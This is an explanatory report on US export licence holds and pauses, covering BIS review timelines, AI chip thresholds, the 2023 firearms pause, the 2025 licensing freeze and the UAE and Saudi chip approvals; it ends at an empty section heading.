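# Export licence holds and pauses: their effects on AI research and allied supply chains

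## How an export licence is reviewed and how the review can stop

An export licence is a government's permission to send a specific item to a specific buyer abroad. Most American goods are exported without one. The main exceptions are weapons, which the State Department handles under a separate system, and dual-use goods, which the Congressional Research Service (2018) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. Congress has the constitutional power to regulate foreign commerce and has delegated the control of exports to the executive branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since 2022 those rules have covered the advanced chips that companies and universities use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models.

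An exporter who needs a licence may not ship until BIS grants it, so an undecided application blocks the shipment just as a refusal would. A licence hold is any period in which BIS could decide an application but does not. A licence pause is a government decision to stop processing a whole class of applications for a time. Between 2023 and December 2026, holds and pauses affected data centres in the Gulf, chip sales to China, orders from allied companies and the work of individual researchers.

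The chip controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them, aimed chiefly at China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a new measure of chip performance and a longer list of countries. According to the National Law Review (2023), it kept the licence requirement for all of China and took effect on 16 November 2023. In the same package BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, to the Entity List, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Exports to an organisation on that list need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden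 administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and also covered some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to the same firm's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and allied governments protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

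### Who needs a licence

Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and gives each entry a classification number. Advanced AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell fall under 3A090, and the servers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. A company unsure of its product's classification can ask BIS, which commits to answering within 14 calendar days.

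The test for a chip rests mainly on total processing performance, or TPP. The EAR define it with a short formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip handles. A chip works faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from gaining or losing by changing the format. If a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts.

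The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 495 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast. The figure is usually rounded to 16,000, which agrees with a TechCrunch estimate, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

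3A090 covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The H100 exceeds both the 4,800 TPP limit and the density limit more than threefold. The density test was added in 2023. The 2022 rule was based on computing power and the speed of the links between chips, and Nvidia responded with versions for China that had the same computing power but slower links.

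The next factor is the destination country. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and one country can belong to several. Groups A:1 and A:5 include close partners such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, which are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others by The Vanguard USA's count. For this purpose China includes Hong Kong, while the rules mention Macau separately. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are both in D:4, which is why these two American partners came to need licences for AI chips.

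The partners that a rule or a pause spares are core allies, usually the countries in country group A:1 or A:5 and sometimes Taiwan, which is in neither. The exact list varies and can leave out countries that a newcomer might expect to find there. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, points out that chip designers headquartered in Israel fall outside A:1, A:5 and Taiwan.

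Advanced AI chips need a licence for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for Macau. Since November 2026 they also need one for five further countries, with an exception for American companies. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Ireland needs a licence just as a buyer in Shanghai does, because the EAR also apply the requirement based on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. Until the November 2026 rule, however, the same company could lawfully rent time on such chips in a data centre outside China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes.

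BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for stated goods or customers. A licence may be needed even when nothing is shipped, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

As of December 2026, a Japanese university that buys H100s for its own use and has no owner in a D:5 country needs no US licence, so a licence hold cannot affect its order.

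### How reviewers start: two licensing policies

The EAR set a licensing policy for each kind of item and destination, which serves as the reviewers' starting point. Under a presumption of denial, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses the application unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it. Case-by-case review starts with no presumption either way. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain semiconductors for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

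Case-by-case review can still carry heavy conditions. Under the China change printed in the Federal Register, for example, a supplier's total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The applicant must also show that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from American orders. The outcome is much harder for an exporter to predict under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial, and the time limits for the decision are the same under both.

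### From filing to decision

Every export licence application must reach a decision or go to the President within 90 calendar days of registration. President Bill Clinton set this limit on 5 December 1995 in Executive Order 12981, published in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried it into Part 750 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*.

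Suppose a server maker in California wants to sell 500 H200 chips to a cloud company in Riyadh. It files an application with BIS, which by law cannot charge a fee. The 90 days begin when BIS enters the application into its electronic system, not on the day of filing. If gaps in the form prevent this and BIS cannot reach the applicant, it returns the application unregistered.

BIS then has nine days for its first steps. Its officers check the classification, ask for missing documents, and assess the end use and the reliability of each party to the sale, using intelligence where they have it. They may decide the case alone. Otherwise they refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, each of which can review any application and may tell BIS which types it does not want to see. Defense concentrates on goods that BIS controls for national security and regional stability, Energy on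 nuclear matters, and State on nearly all of these plus sanctions and human rights. AI chips require a licence on regional stability grounds, so Defense and State are the main outside reviewers of chip applications. Because Saudi Arabia is in the missile-technology group, the Riyadh application might also go to a specialist committee on missile exports, which State chairs.

Each department has 10 days to say what information it lacks and 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If it makes no recommendation within 30 days, the rules treat it as having no objection.

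When the departments disagree, the case goes first to the Operating Committee, chaired by an appointee of the Secretary of Commerce. The committee does not normally vote. The chair hears the departments, and sometimes the applicant in person, and then decides. In 2018 Congress allowed majority votes there for a few subjects, including "emerging or foundational technology", according to the U.S. Code. A department that loses may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, then to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of cabinet members, and finally to the President. The Advisory Committee and the Board both decide by majority vote. An appeal to the Advisory Committee needs the signature of a Senate-confirmed official, and later appeals need that of the department's head, so a department is unlikely to appeal a routine case.

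If BIS registers the Riyadh application on 1 March and everyone uses all the time allowed, the calendar runs as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 days | 10 March |
| State, Defense and Energy give recommendations | 30 days | 9 April |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 days | 23 April |
| A dissenting department appeals | 5 days | 28 April |
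| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 days | 9 May |
| A dissenting department appeals | 5 days | 14 May |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 days | 25 May |
| A dissenting department appeals to the President | 5 days | 30 May |

The steps add up to 90 days. If everyone agrees on an application, its review should end by early April. Neither the order nor the EAR sets a time limit for the President.

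### Days that do not count

The real calendar can be much longer, because several events stop the clock. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists eight of them, and five matter for AI chips:

- The applicant agrees to a delay, for example while it answers questions or considers conditions that BIS has proposed.
- US officials carry out a pre-licence check, in which they establish who the foreign buyer is and whether it is reliable.
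- The United States asks the buyer's government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods.
- A treaty partner or an international export-control body has a right to consultation or review.
- BIS must notify Congress before it issues the licence.

Time also stops between a department's request for more information and the arrival of the answer.

Some of these exceptions have their own deadlines. Time spent on a pre-licence check does not count towards the review time only if officials request the check within five days of deciding that they need it and finish their analysis within five days. For government assurances, the request must reach the Secretary of State within five days, State must approach the foreign government within ten more, and BIS must issue the licence within five days of the reply. Nothing limits how long the foreign government may take to reply. This matters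 for large sales to Gulf states, where assurances against diversion (the movement of chips to a forbidden user after a lawful-looking sale) are often the central issue. Delays agreed with the applicant also have no time limit. In principle a company can refuse a delay, but it then risks that officials who feel they lack the facts will deny the licence.

A freeze on a whole class of applications is not one of the eight circumstances that stop the 90-day review period, so the period formally keeps running when the government pauses licensing.

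### How an application can end

There are five possible results, if one counts the absence of a result.

- Approval. A licence for goods covers a stated quantity and value, for the buyer and use in the application, and normally lasts four years. BIS often attaches conditions, such as reports from the buyer. The exporter must pass these on to the other parties in writing and answers for the proper use of the licence. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue.
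- Return without action. BIS sends the application back with no ruling, either because the export needs no licence or because it could not get an essential defect corrected. If the company files again, BIS treats this as a new application and the count starts from zero.
- Notice of intent to deny. BIS must send this within five days of deciding to refuse. The letter gives the legal basis, the considerations behind the decision so far as security allows, any changes that would make BIS think again, and the name of an official to talk to. The applicant has 20 days to respond.
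- Denial. Unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the notice. The applicant then has 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department.
- No decision. The application stays open.

In the Riyadh case, if the departments agreed on a refusal on 9 April and BIS sent its notice on 14 April, the denial would become final on 29 May, and the server maker could appeal until 13 July. The company would know the reasons and could redesign the sale to address them, perhaps with fewer chips or a different operator. A company whose application stays open receives no reasons and has no decision to appeal. If the Defense Department does not respond within 30 days, it is treated as consenting, but no rule grants a licence if BIS has not decided after 90 days.

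This is why a hold can cost an exporter more than a refusal, at least when the buyer can go elsewhere. A hold can also be useful to a government, because officials can withhold approval while they negotiate with the buyer's country or settle a disagreement among themselves, without having to defend a refusal to an ally.

### What the law requires on speed, and why applicants cannot sue for it

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave export licensing a new statutory basis. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up a procedure that ensures decisions "in an expeditious manner" and is open with applicants about the status of their applications and the reasons for any denial. A non-binding "sense of Congress" provision calls for best efforts to finish applications generally within 30 days. It is also the sense of Congress that export controls should be administered consistently with the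 procedures in the 1995 order.

Under section 7, the 1995 order serves only the internal management of the executive branch and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. The 2018 Act exempts export licensing from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including sections 701 to 706, which people ordinarily use to ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision or compel one that the agency has unreasonably delayed. Review was already restricted under the older Export Administration Act. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, wrote that licensing decisions under that Act were final and unreviewable. Applicants can still bring constitutional claims, or claims that officials acted wholly outside their statute, but a late answer on a chip order is unlikely to support either.

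The 90-day limit is an instruction from the President to his own departments, and BIS repeats it in its regulations. If the departments miss it, the remedy lies with the President or Congress. In June 2026, Meeks (2026), a Democratic congressman from New York, proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that BIS explain the delay to any applicant still waiting after 120 days. BIS would also have to report to Congress every quarter on its processing times and on application statuses, including "on hold without action". Meeks argues that long delays create uncertainty for exporters and can lead them to lose business to foreign companies. His amendment would not make the 90-day limit binding, because under its wording the Secretary "should" decide by then. Its findings also describe the 1995 order as codified in the 2018 Act, which is more than the Act's wording supports.

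### Four events that all go by the name of a pause

News reports use the word "pause" for several different things, and it helps to ask in each case who acted and which goods stopped.

| Event | Who acts | Exports that stop | Exports that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence pause | The government | Those in the paused class that have no licence yet | Goods that need no licence; shipments under existing licences |
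| Suspension of issued licences | BIS | Shipments under those licences, even goods already at sea | Goods that need no licence; shipments under other licences |
| Suspension of a rule | BIS, by a published notice | None | Those that the rule would have restricted |
| Shipment halt | The supplier | Whatever the supplier holds back, lawful or not | Other suppliers' sales |

A licence pause hurts companies unevenly. A firm that obtained a large four-year licence a month earlier can keep shipping until it has used up the licensed quantity, while a competitor whose application is halfway through review is blocked at once. The effect on trade is therefore small in the first weeks and grows as old licences run out.

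The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can suspend an issued licence much more abruptly than it can refuse an application. Its rules allow it to revise, suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It may stop a transaction at any stage and order goods in transit to be returned or unloaded at any port of call. An applicant facing refusal has 20 days to respond, but the rule on suspension gives a licence holder no such period, although the holder may already have built a factory or signed contracts in reliance on the licence. Validated end-users, which are named foreign sites that may receive specified goods without a separate licence for each shipment, face a similar risk.

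When BIS suspends a rule, exports get easier. The main current example of a suspended rule is the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. Before it, a subsidiary was not subject to its parent's restrictions unless it was itself on the Entity List. The rule extended those restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It adds their stakes together, so a company with two listed owners holding 30% and 20% is covered, in an example from the National Law Review. The rule does not automatically apply to a firm in which a listed company holds 40%, even if that company appoints the board. It also does not cover American companies, whoever owns them.

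On 10 November 2025, after six weeks, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for one year. According to the same article, Washington agreed to this in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earth minerals. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the trade truce with China would run two months longer, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from prior notice and public comment requirements, and it made the change without either. Unless BIS acts again, the rule returns on that date, and sales to some buyers who can now receive goods freely will need licences. Any of those sales could then be held.

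The Affiliates Rule has less effect on AI chips than on ordinary goods. A subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China already needs a licence for AI chips, wherever the subsidiary is and whether or not the parent is on the Entity List. Without the rule, unlisted subsidiaries can buy ordinary goods with no licence application.

The AI Diffusion Rule was suspended less formally. From May 2025 to November 2026, its text stayed in the regulations while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) declined to enforce it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which removed the rule, states that it "has never been enforced". The suspension was still awkward for exporters because the rule had also written some earlier BIS guidance into the regulations, and, as Morrison Foerster observes, it was unclear which of those parts remained valid. The formal stay of the Affiliates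 Rule, by contrast, gave companies a date and a published text.

Shipments can stop without any government action. A supplier may halt deliveries while it waits for a licence or for clear rules, usually because it is liable for violations and may learn only later that a sale needed permission. The doubt is often about who owns the customer. Once the Affiliates Rule returns, an exporter that knows a listed party holds a share in a customer, but cannot find out how large the share is, must settle the question, obtain a licence or identify an exception before it ships. Some exporters will wait. The National Law Review advises companies to check before January 2027 whether their contracts allow them to hold or cancel a shipment, which suggests that its lawyers expect such halts.

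The customer may find it hard to tell a shipment halt from a licence hold, because in both cases the chips do not arrive and the supplier mentions export rules. The remedies differ because in a licence hold BIS has an application, which the customer's government can raise in Washington. In a halt there may be no application, in which case BIS has nothing to decide and the 90 days have not begun.

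## Two pauses on new applications: firearms in 2023 and the general freeze of February 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a licence pause for civilian firearms in October 2023. In February 2025, according to exporters' lawyers, it stopped work on new applications of nearly every kind without publishing anything about it. Neither pause was aimed at AI chips, but the 2025 freeze also affected chip applications.

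### The firearms pause of October 2023

On 27 October 2023 BIS stopped issuing new licences for many firearms sales. Its question-and-answer document, *Firearms Pause & Review* (2023), sets out the terms. The pause applied only to sales to non-government buyers, and covered four entries on the control list, for firearms, shotguns, components and ammunition. BIS expected it to last about 90 days, until 25 January 2024. In that time the Commerce Department would review its licensing policy and look for ways to keep guns from buyers who might use them for crime or human rights abuses, or to destabilise a region. The law firm Wiley, in *Commerce Department Announces 90-Day Pause on Firearms and Ammunition Export Licenses*, also mentions recent criticism of how BIS handled firearms exports and dealt with the industry.

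BIS exempted buyers in Ukraine, Israel and the countries of group A:1 from the pause. The notice describes A:1 as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. The pause therefore applied to private buyers in Taiwan but not in Germany. BIS also exempted government, military and police buyers in any country if the application named them.

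Exporters could still file, but BIS marked each affected application "Hold Without Action" until the pause ended. It did the same with applications already under review on 27 October, even if the company had waited two months and was close to a decision. If an application included any paused item, BIS held the whole application.

Licences BIS had already issued stayed valid, and small shipments of parts could still leave without a licence under an existing exception. BIS promised to tell exporters when the pause was over. The International Trade Administration, another part of the Commerce Department, stopped accepting new requests for help selling guns and ammunition to the same private buyers.

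The 90-day estimate proved too short, as BIS published the rule that followed the review on 30 April 2024, 186 days after the pause began. According to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds Biden Era Firearms Export Rule* (2025), most applicants had to upload purchase orders, import permits, and passports or identity cards, and the rule also restricted how long licences stayed valid. American gun makers and distributors complained repeatedly during the comment period, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Department of Commerce Restores Firearms Licensing Policy of First Trump Administration*. The new administration withdrew almost all of the rule on 30 September 2025. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year describes the rule as a ban on firearms exports to 36 countries that did nothing for national security. This is the judgement of the officials who repealed the rule, and they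 give no figures to support it. The pause led to the stricter policy that its organisers wanted, and the policy lasted 17 months.

### What exporters noticed in February 2025

BIS published no terms for the 2025 freeze. What outsiders know comes from lawyers, freight companies, trade journalists and officials who spoke anonymously.

Most accounts put the start of the general freeze at about 5 February 2025. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll wrote in *Department of Commerce Pauses Processing of All New Export License Applications* that licensing officers had confirmed they were instructed to hold every new application filed after that date without action. Green Worldwide Shipping, a freight forwarder, asked BIS on 14 February and got the same answer, which it passed on to customers in *BIS Pauses New Export License Applications* (2025). The law-firm blog International Trade Insights reported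 that BIS was citing a "policy review". The newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (WTTL, 2025) reported that BIS had still made no formal announcement as late as 24 February.

By these accounts, the freeze covered every type of goods that BIS licenses. Buchanan did not expect it to affect the State Department's weapons licences. None of the accounts mentions an exempt country. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* reports that lawyers and industry officials worried about deliveries to NATO allies, and especially about a class of BIS-listed goods that includes parts for foreign military equipment. An official told Buchanan that certain urgent applications might still get through, but BIS did not publish criteria for urgency.

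The effect on AI chips was narrower, because many chip sales to close allies needed no licence. If BIS had enforced the AI Diffusion Rule from May 2025, many more chip sales would have needed licences from an office that was struggling to issue any.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, told its members that, according to its sources, BIS had not imposed a formal hold. In this account, James Rockas, the acting under secretary in charge of the bureau, had asked to review licences and the licensing process, which caused delays. Licensing officers, aware of the legal time limits, then put some applications into a hold status. The accounts differ over who made the decision. Buchanan's officers described an instruction, while the SIA described officers responding to delays caused by the review. In both accounts the result for exporters was the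 same, and the 90-day period kept running.

The freeze may also have delayed applications filed before 5 February. In Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025), one anonymous former senior export control official claims that staff were printing out applications on which all the departments had already agreed, so that Rockas could decide them himself. Exporters had probably filed most of these before the held applications, which the departments had not begun to review. Three other people told the publication that Rockas had asked to examine many applications.

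The former official called this a breach of the Export Control Reform Act and wrote to every member of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees BIS. It is unclear whether it was a breach. The rules give the under secretary a role in settling appeals but do not define one outside them, according to a Bloomberg investigation published by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That does not clearly bar an under secretary from looking at a file, and an exporter could not easily have taken the question to court.

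### What BIS told applicants, and the link to the trade policy review

Nine export control lawyers and advisers told Export Compliance Daily that when exporters called BIS, staff attributed the pause to a policy review and did not know when it would end. Doug Jacobson, a trade lawyer with several clients whose applications were stuck, said the head of the bureau's munitions division had confirmed the freeze to one of those clients, but that nobody at BIS would put anything in writing. The press office did not answer repeated questions.

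The review that staff mentioned is probably the one President Donald Trump ordered on 20 January 2025. In a trade policy memorandum, he told the Commerce and State Departments to examine the export control system and recommend ways to close loopholes through which technology reaches strategic rivals. Their report was due on 1 April, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Trump Places His Early Mark on Export Controls*. Akin Gump also cites reporting that BIS and other agencies added levels of licence review from 5 February.

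The link between the halt and the memorandum is still an inference. In The Korea Times' *Trump's US government shake-up hits agency enforcing export controls aimed at China* (2025), a story from the South China Morning Post, trade lawyer Olga Torres said only that the halt could be tied to the memorandum. Other analysts in the article blamed the general upheaval in federal agencies that month. Matthew Borman and Eileen Albanese, two senior career officials with long experience of licensing, lost their posts at about the same time. Jacobson pointed to the lack of political leaders at BIS and to years of complaints from Republican lawmakers that it approved too many sales to China. These explanations are compatible, since an acting head who wants to check every approval against a policy his superiors have not yet written will slow the work, particularly when experienced staff are leaving.

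### An end that BIS did not announce

The freeze seemed to lift in the second half of February, when some applicants began to receive licences. Export Compliance Daily checked the online application status system and found that some February applications had moved from "Hold Without Action" to review by other departments, and that BIS had approved one licence, with conditions, on 25 February. Robert Burkett, the bureau's chief of staff, replaced Rockas as acting under secretary around the same time. Several industry lawyers believed BIS was still holding sensitive applications, such as those for advanced technology going to China.

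In March BIS officials told an industry conference that licensing would soon return to normal. Days later the bureau reinstated the pause, according to four people who spoke to Export Compliance Daily. By June BIS had lifted and restored it several times, according to the publication's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025) and its August article *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says* (2025).

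Bloomberg reports a broader pause, in which licensing officers were told soon after the inauguration to suspend all processing temporarily. It says the suspension lasted for months and was in force in March 2025. Its evidence is one unnamed person and photographs of an officer's operating procedures. Processing cannot have stopped completely from early February to the end of March, because a licence was approved on 25 February. A pause that BIS lifted and then restored would fit both accounts.

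Officials have disputed that a pause took place. At an advisory committee meeting in June 2025, Tim Mooney, who then ran the bureau's regulatory policy division, told industry members that licences were moving but some took a little longer. One member replied that they had not seen a licence come out since January. Later in the meeting, Katherine Moy, a trade lawyer at Microsoft, said that licensing had "basically ground to a halt" over six months. According to Bloomberg, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary since March 2025, told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the bureau's statistics showed no change. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called that account of the meeting false. The annual report for 2025 lists the autumn government shutdown as a cause of slower reviews but does not mention a freeze.

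The evidence for a broad hold in mid-February is strong. BIS staff told several firms about it separately, and the bureau's own system showed applications on hold. The evidence for later months is thinner, and a renewed pause is harder to distinguish from slow processing. Delays continued, and in July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren was still citing reports of routine applications held indefinitely, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026).

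### Whether new officials needed a general pause

A new administration has reason to slow licensing, because a four-year licence that BIS issued in February 2025 could outlast the President's term. Waiting a few weeks to approve a licence also does less damage than revoking it a year later, when the holder has come to rely on it.

The new leaders also wanted a stricter policy in at least one area, sales to companies on the Entity List. BIS's 2025 report says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for such sales, most of them to the Chinese firms Huawei and SMIC, a chip manufacturer. BIS granted 16 in the last three quarters of 2025. If officers had kept applying the old policy in February, they might have approved sales that their new superiors would have refused.

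This argument supports a pause on sales to listed companies, or to China more generally. The memorandum of 20 January was also about strategic rivals. But the freeze seems to have applied equally to orders from a German machine builder and a Chinese chip factory. BIS knew how to write a narrower pause, having done so 16 months earlier. International Trade Insights lists other targeted holds, on exports to SMIC and Huawei and on firearms for Peru, Ecuador and Guatemala.

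Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer and former senior BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily that he was unaware of any earlier sweeping freeze, and Jacobson did not recall one either. An industry official with more than two decades in the field said, "I've never seen them stop like this." These are recollections, and the article does not mention any search of the bureau's records.

The freeze did not quickly produce a policy. In June 2025 Mooney said that BIS had issued few rules since January because its leaders had been working out their priorities, and that guidance was only beginning to arrive. Missing leaders do not explain the whole freeze. The Senate confirmed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 February, and the SIA expected licensing to recover once he and other appointees were in place. But the reported second pause came in late March, when Lutnick had been in office for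 over a month and Kessler had also arrived.

The freeze mainly hurt exporters that had already promised delivery. Wolf said that most American goods have foreign equivalents and that a buyer who cannot get the American version will pay more for another. Torres described European buyers who begin to doubt their American supplier when they hear of possible delays. Another former official feared the freeze would damage the country's reputation as a reliable source of important technology. None of them estimated lost sales. Jacobson acknowledged that two weeks was a short time but warned that the problems would grow the longer the freeze went on.

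Uncertainty about the length of the wait may have been worse for exporters than the wait itself. Suppose an American company sells laboratory equipment to customers in Germany and Taiwan and needs a licence for each sale. It files both applications on 10 February 2025 and has promised delivery by 30 April. BIS took 60 days on average in 2024, so the company expects answers around 11 April, in time to ship.

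If BIS had announced a 90-day pause on 5 February with the same exemptions as in 2023, the German application would have gone ahead. The Taiwanese one would have been on hold until early May. The company would have known on the day it filed that it could not keep its promise, and it could have asked for a later date or turned the order down. Under the actual freeze, it learned from a phone call, if at all, that both applications were on hold for an unknown time. It could not promise either customer a date or tell them whether to buy elsewhere.

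### What published terms change

The table compares the terms of the two pauses as far as they are known.

| | Firearms, October 2023 | General freeze, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for the terms | BIS's own notice | Lawyers, freight companies, trade press and unnamed officials |
| Goods | Firearms, shotguns, components and ammunition | Everything BIS licenses, by most accounts |
| Buyers spared | Group A:1, Ukraine, Israel, and governments everywhere | None known; some urgent cases might get through |
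| Applications already filed | Held | Outside the reported instruction, but some probably delayed |
| Licences already issued | Still valid | No reported change |
| Stated length | About 90 days | None |
| End | New rule in April 2024 | Partial restart in late February, then a reported second pause |

The published 2023 pause was stricter in one respect. It held applications already under review, whereas the reported 2025 instruction covered only new ones. The new rule also came three months after the 90 days had run out, so exporters could not rely on the stated end date to tell customers when to expect an answer.

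Even so, the date was useful because, once it had passed, exporters could cite the bureau's own words and ask BIS why the pause was still in force. In 2025 they had no such date, and BIS officials could describe the same period as a review, a delay or normal business.

Published terms also make it easier for Congress to object. On 16 November 2023, 20 days after the firearms notice, senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the pause, quoting its length and the list of exempt countries from the announcement (Senator Paul's office, 2023). Senator Mark Warner, who sat on the committee that oversees BIS, introduced a bill on 26 February 2025 to give Congress more control over the agency's licensing. His spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily that he had not been aware of the freeze. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee for export controls, had not known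 of it either.

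## AI chip licences for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, 2023 to 2026

From 2024 US officials slowed a small number of very large chip orders for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia because of who the buyers were. The two countries' national AI companies waited until November 2025 for their approvals. The freeze of February 2025, by contrast, held up orders with little regard to who had placed them.

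### How two partners came under the chip rules

In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips from China to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, about 40 of them according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Saudi Arabia and the UAE were both in D:4, the missile-technology group. From mid-November 2023 an American company needed a licence to send H100s to Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, even for its own data centre.

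The most prominent buyer was G42, an Emirati AI company with a cloud division called Core42. Its investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national-security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times.

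In May 2024 Bloomberg News reported that US officials had slowed licences for large shipments of AI chips to the Middle East while they carried out a national security review. The government published no terms or end date for the review. A Saudi university's supercomputer was among the projects that had to wait for a licence.

The officials saw two ways in which Chinese organisations could benefit from chips in the Gulf. A dealer could resell the chips and ship them to China. The reporter Lim, writing in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, attributes the Biden administration's restrictions in the region to this kind of diversion through third countries. A Chinese company could also rent time over the internet on chips that stayed in Abu Dhabi. US rules still allowed this, but licence conditions gave officials some control over it.

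G42 had begun to distance itself from China before the reported slowdown. In December 2023 its chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. The 2024 review cannot have caused either step, although G42 already knew it would need licences.

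In September 2024 BIS created a way for foreign data centres to become validated end-users after one detailed security review. BIS abolished this scheme in November 2026 along with the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight.

### Agreements in May 2025, approvals in November

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warned companies about letting Chinese AI developers train models on American chips. It also gave exporters new warning signs of illegal diversion, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. President Trump was in the Gulf that week. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a series of multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure agreements signed during the visit and calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy".

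The agreements left the licence requirement for group D:4 in place, so each large sale still needed approval. G42 and Humain, the Saudi government-backed AI company, received approval after another six months.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had granted it licences in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE. Officials had therefore approved chips for an American company's own data centres while G42 was still waiting.

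The Commerce Department announced the approvals for G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025. Under its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. This is a large order but a modest part of what the two countries plan to build. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 35,000 of them need about 70 megawatts. Lim reports that the Saudi and American sides agreed that same week on a 500-megawatt data centre, which Humain would build with Nvidia and Elon Musk's company xAI. Humain's approved chips would use about a seventh of that power.

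Both approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the announcement does not specify. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them that day, which suggests that the department announced the sales before settling all the terms. According to Lim, BIS planned strict protocols to keep the chips from Huawei and other sanctioned firms, and continuous monitoring afterwards.

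### Investment as a condition

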